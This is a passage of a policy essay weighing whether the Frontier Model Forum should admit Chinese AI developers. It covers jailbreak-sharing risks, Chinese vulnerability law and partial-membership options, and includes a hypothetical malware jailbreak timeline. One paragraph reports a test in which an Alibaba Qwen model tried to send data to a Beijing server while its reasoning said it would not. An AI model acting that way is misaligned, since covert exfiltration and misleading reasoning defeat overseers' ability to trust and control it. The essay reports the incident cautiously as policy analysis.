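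The policy has some weaknesses that an admissions committee should notice. DeepSeek relies on experts' judgement rather than numerical limits, and it does not promise to publish the full analysis behind an L3 release. Most members of the internal committee that can hold back a release work for DeepSeek. The tiers also depend partly on competitors. If another company released a dangerous open model, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall into L1 and would not undergo the red-line analysis. This is partly reasonable, because a model adds less danger when people can already download a more dangerous one, but it means that one careless developer could lower the standard for the others.

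### Applying the criteria

Alibaba has the clearest case for admission based on capability. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company kept this model's weights closed, unlike those of its earlier flagship models. This makes Alibaba a more suitable partner for exchanging jailbreaks, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can fix it for all users. But Alibaba is not known to have published a risk policy comparable to DeepSeek's.

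| Forum requirement | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can develop or deploy frontier models | Probably | Probably | Yes, on its own benchmark results |
| Publicly acknowledges the risks | Yes, at Seoul | Yes | Partly, through the 2024 commitments |
| Publishes guidelines | None known | Yes, in summary | None comparable known |
| Reviews can stop a release | Promised, without public evidence | Yes on paper, but new | Unclear |
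| Supports outside research | Unclear | Partly | Partly |
| Will take part and pay for three years | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The judgements on outside research are the most debatable. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many models that independent researchers can download, test and modify, which may help those researchers more than a small grant would. But the Forum wants evidence that a member supports third-party evaluation, and letting outsiders test a finished model demands less of a developer than giving them access before release.

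On public evidence, none of the three clearly meets every requirement, and DeepSeek comes closest. It mainly lacks proof that the new procedures work. The Forum would have to be careful about how much proof it demanded, because when it admitted Amazon and Meta in May 2024, both had issued general guidance but neither would publish its frontier safety framework for about another nine months. A Chinese applicant that faced a much stricter test could reasonably complain of an unwritten nationality rule.

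### The case against admission

The most immediate danger is that someone would exploit a weakness that a member has reported. If a member reports a jailbreak that makes its model write working malware, every recipient can try it until the member fixes the model. Even if a Chinese company did not misuse the jailbreak, an employee might leak it or hackers might steal it, as could also happen at an American company. But each new recipient adds some risk, and many Americans think Chinese recipients would add more than others.

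Anthropic has already made a similar decision. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find and repair flaws in their own software. By July 2026 the project had grown to about 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A powerful model is more useful to an attacker than a single jailbreak, so Anthropic might still share some information with Chinese developers, but these decisions suggest that at least one Forum member would oppose giving them full membership.

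Delaying disclosure would reduce this danger considerably. Members could repair their own models before telling a Chinese developer about a jailbreak that might also affect its models. The developer would still learn of it before the details became public. Delay works less well for findings about what a model can do, since these could remain dangerous for years.

Chinese law is a more specific obstacle. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese member might be unable to refuse if officials demanded the Forum's material. Under rules on software vulnerabilities that took effect in September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own network product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also restrict sharing unpublished flaws with foreign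 organisations other than the affected product's maker.

It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under these rules. If it does, a warning from Anthropic that also applied to DeepSeek's model could reach a Chinese ministry before every American member had fixed the problem. The rules could also limit what DeepSeek shares in return. DeepSeek could tell Anthropic about a flaw in Claude, because Anthropic makes Claude, but it might not be allowed to tell Google about the same flaw. It might also not be allowed to tell any American member about an unpublished flaw in its own model.

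Supporters of admission can reply that American companies also have to obey their government, as Anthropic did when Washington ordered it to keep foreigners from using its models. That is a fair point about double standards, but it doesn't make shared information any safer. A better reply is that members could assume Beijing would see anything they sent, and choose what to share accordingly. They would then share much less, but they might still share jailbreaks that had already been fixed or methods for testing chatbots.

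Concern about Chinese government access has already influenced policy elsewhere. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* notes that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked or banned DeepSeek's app on government devices because of how the company handles data. These decisions concerned users' data, so they are only indirect evidence about a confidential exchange between companies. But they show that if DeepSeek were admitted, Forum members would have to defend the decision to governments that do not trust the company with much less sensitive information.

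The distillation dispute has damaged trust further, and it counts most against DeepSeek, the company that best fits the criteria. FDD traces the accusations to January 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft alleged that DeepSeek had taken material from ChatGPT. Independent experts later suspected DeepSeek of copying Google's Gemini. As a member, DeepSeek would have to work with two of the Forum's founders, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have accused it of stealing from them.

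AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, found one of Alibaba's Qwen models trying to send data to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, although the model's reasoning had indicated that it would not. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and one model's behaviour in a test does not show that the company intended it. The Forum could usefully ask Alibaba for an explanation and let other members repeat the test. But people who already suspect Chinese companies would see the report as confirmation.

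The Center for American Progress argues that governments can discuss AI risks without trusting each other if they share an interest. This argument is less convincing for confidential exchanges between companies. Two governments can announce that they both want to prevent an AI disaster without revealing anything, but an engineer who describes an unrepaired flaw has to trust the listener immediately not to misuse the information.

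Even if a Chinese member followed every rule, the other members might share less. American companies are already cautious about sharing information with one another. According to FDD, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a 2014 opinion that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break competition law, but they left doubts about information that could reveal business details or affect prices. A Chinese member would add questions about export controls and Congress. Members might then share only what their lawyers had cleared, and the Forum would lose the early, half-understood warnings that are often the most valuable.

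The best argument against admitting Chinese developers as full members is probably that existing members would speak less candidly, since no rule can make people volunteer what they would rather keep quiet. Nuclear operators speak candidly to Chinese colleagues who inspect their plants, but they have less to fear from competitors and attackers. The effect on candour is hard to test, because the Forum would need to compare the number and quality of warnings before and after it admitted a new member, and it publishes neither.

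Opponents could add that membership would give a Chinese developer unearned credit for safety. In the discussion thread *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, one commenter says that some industry groups are powerful and others are "just a cheap way to get good PR", but does not know which kind the Forum is. 刘 is similarly cautious about DeepSeek, and wonders whether companies will follow their own safety rules when those rules conflict with profits.

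This objection is correct, but it applies to American members as well. The Forum does not audit any of its members, so membership is weak evidence of safety whatever the company's nationality. The remedy would be independent audits of every member. A Chinese state television post discussed by the Center for American Progress demanded third-party audits of American AI companies before Washington asked China to restrict its own. An auditor could read DeepSeek's internal analysis of an L3 release and, without publishing the details, confirm that the margin of safety existed.

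### Forms short of full membership

Most of these objections are to sharing particular kinds of information. They apply much less to a Chinese company attending a workshop on how to test for biological risks, so the Forum could offer something less than full membership.

| Form | What the Chinese company would get | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer status | A seat at selected workshops, without a vote | Easy to start and to end | Little it could not learn from published work |
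| Tiered access | Some confidential warnings, often after a delay | Gives practical protection | Members must agree on what belongs in each tier |
| Membership for published work | A say in drafts, standards and priorities | Few problems with export law | No warning of new attacks |
| Chinese counterpart body with a liaison | Warnings passed between two organisations | Reaches many companies at once | Slower, and Chinese officials would probably see everything |
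| New body in a neutral country | Equal membership under jointly written rules | No founding American members to judge applicants | Years of work, and the same national laws |

**Observer status** would mostly help people get to know one another. That has some value, because an engineer who has met a counterpart in Hangzhou knows whom to call in an emergency. Observers would have to leave when members discussed unpublished weaknesses. If this happened often, they might reasonably question why they were attending, so the Forum would need to plan some meetings entirely around public material.

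**Tiered access** resembles the associate membership that consultants recommended to GIFCT in 2021. The first tier might give access to drafts and test methods, and the second to jailbreaks that all affected members had already fixed. Only full members would see unfixed flaws, detailed accounts of dangerous abilities and evidence about distillation. A company could move up after several years without a leak, but members would need to agree beforehand on what counted as good behaviour so that a competitor couldn't keep the company in the lowest tier indefinitely.

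A company whose **membership covered only published work** could help write guidance such as the Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks. Export rules would be a minor obstacle, even for a company like Zhipu, if the participants intend to publish what they write. The obvious problem is the fee, which averages about $500,000 a year per member. A Chinese developer would have little reason to pay that for documents it can download free and drafts on which the Forum already invites comments. To make membership worthwhile, the Forum would need to charge it much less or give it a vote on what to work on next.

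China has two main candidates for a counterpart to the Forum. One is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a state-backed network of universities and research institutes. In a paper on the association, Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that Chinese discussion of catastrophic AI risks and international cooperation on them has become more specific. The other candidate, the AI Industry Alliance, is probably a better match for the Forum because it already has safety commitments from 17 companies.

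Either organisation's closeness to the state would be a weakness, but an obvious one, so American companies would send only what they were willing to let Chinese officials read. The governments could also provide the channel themselves. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which describes research at the think tank IAPS, proposes a "lightweight, but formalized" way to exchange notices and other information about AI incidents. To use it, the two sides would have to agree on which incidents to report. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, made the same point at a forum in Hong Kong, according to Kanchwala.

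A **new body in a neutral country** would be the fairest option but the hardest to create. Chinese developers would help write its rules instead of applying to join a body whose rules their rivals had already written. Singapore would be a plausible host, given its work with MLCommons on a Chinese-language safety test. But American and Chinese companies would still be subject to their own countries' laws there. Reaching an agreement could also be slow, since the Forum took about a year to prepare one on information-sharing for American companies alone.

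A commentary published by LawAI proposes much closer cooperation, in which a leading American laboratory would merge with a leading Chinese one to create the best AI laboratory in the world. Both countries would have access to its models, so neither would need to fear that the other was hiding a better one. The two companies would no longer need to share information as separate firms, but the merger would require trust, and a lack of trust already makes even modest cooperation difficult. Each country would also be strongly tempted to keep a secret laboratory of its own.

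### A jailbreak that affects both countries' models

Suppose an American member of the Forum discovers that formatting requests in a certain way makes its model write working malware. Its engineers download open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba and find that the same trick works on them. This is realistic, since researchers showed in 2023 that attacks developed on open models often worked on closed ones too. The engineers suspect that closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max also have the flaw, but they can't check without using their developers' services.

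Suppose that it takes any developer ten days to repair a model it runs on its own servers, and that the Forum publishes a general warning on day 30. Messages through a liaison take two days. All of these numbers are invented, but they allow a fair comparison:

| Arrangement | When the Chinese developer learns of it | Hosted Chinese model repaired | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No membership, as now | Day 30, unless the finder tells it privately | Day 40 | The published warning |
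| Full membership | Day 0 | Day 10 | The working jailbreak, and which American models it affects |
| Observer status | Day 30 | Day 40 | The published warning, perhaps with advice at a later workshop |
| Tiered access | Day 10, after the American repairs | Day 20 | The jailbreak and how others repaired it |
| Published work only | Day 30, or slightly earlier if it sees the draft | About day 40 | The warning, and perhaps the reasoning behind it |
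| Counterpart body with a liaison | Day 12, if members wait for the American repairs | Day 22 | Whatever the members agree to send |
| New neutral body | Day 0 if the finder shares it there | Day 10 | Probably the jailbreak, if members trust one another |

Full membership would protect users of the Chinese service from day 10, but during those first ten days a leak from the Chinese company could also expose American models. Tiered access would avoid the risk in that period. It would protect users of the Chinese service ten days later than full membership would, but still 20 days sooner than the present arrangement does. Tiered access therefore offers most of the benefit of full membership without most of the danger, as long as the repairs work. They may not, because attackers can often adapt an old jailbreak to get round a new filter.

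The American members would learn something in return only if the Chinese developer reported back. It might say, for instance, that the trick also worked on images, or that the recommended fix made its model refuse harmless questions. The table assumes the developer would be free to report such findings. Under a counterpart body, officials might decide what to send back, and China's vulnerability rules could prevent some reports under any arrangement.

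None of these forms would fix open-weight models that people had already downloaded. DeepSeek could release a corrected version on day 20, but anyone who wanted malware could keep the old one. Early warning would therefore help Alibaba protect Qwen4-Max much more than it would help DeepSeek protect its open-weight models. For open weights, the most useful time to share a jailbreak is before release, when the developer can still test the model against it and use the results to decide whether to publish.

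The Forum plans to try exchanging information with outside developers, which would be an easy way to begin. It could send one Chinese company a small set of jailbreaks that every member had already fixed, ask for a report on which ones worked, and see whether the set leaked. The company would not need membership, and the members would find out whether it told them anything new.
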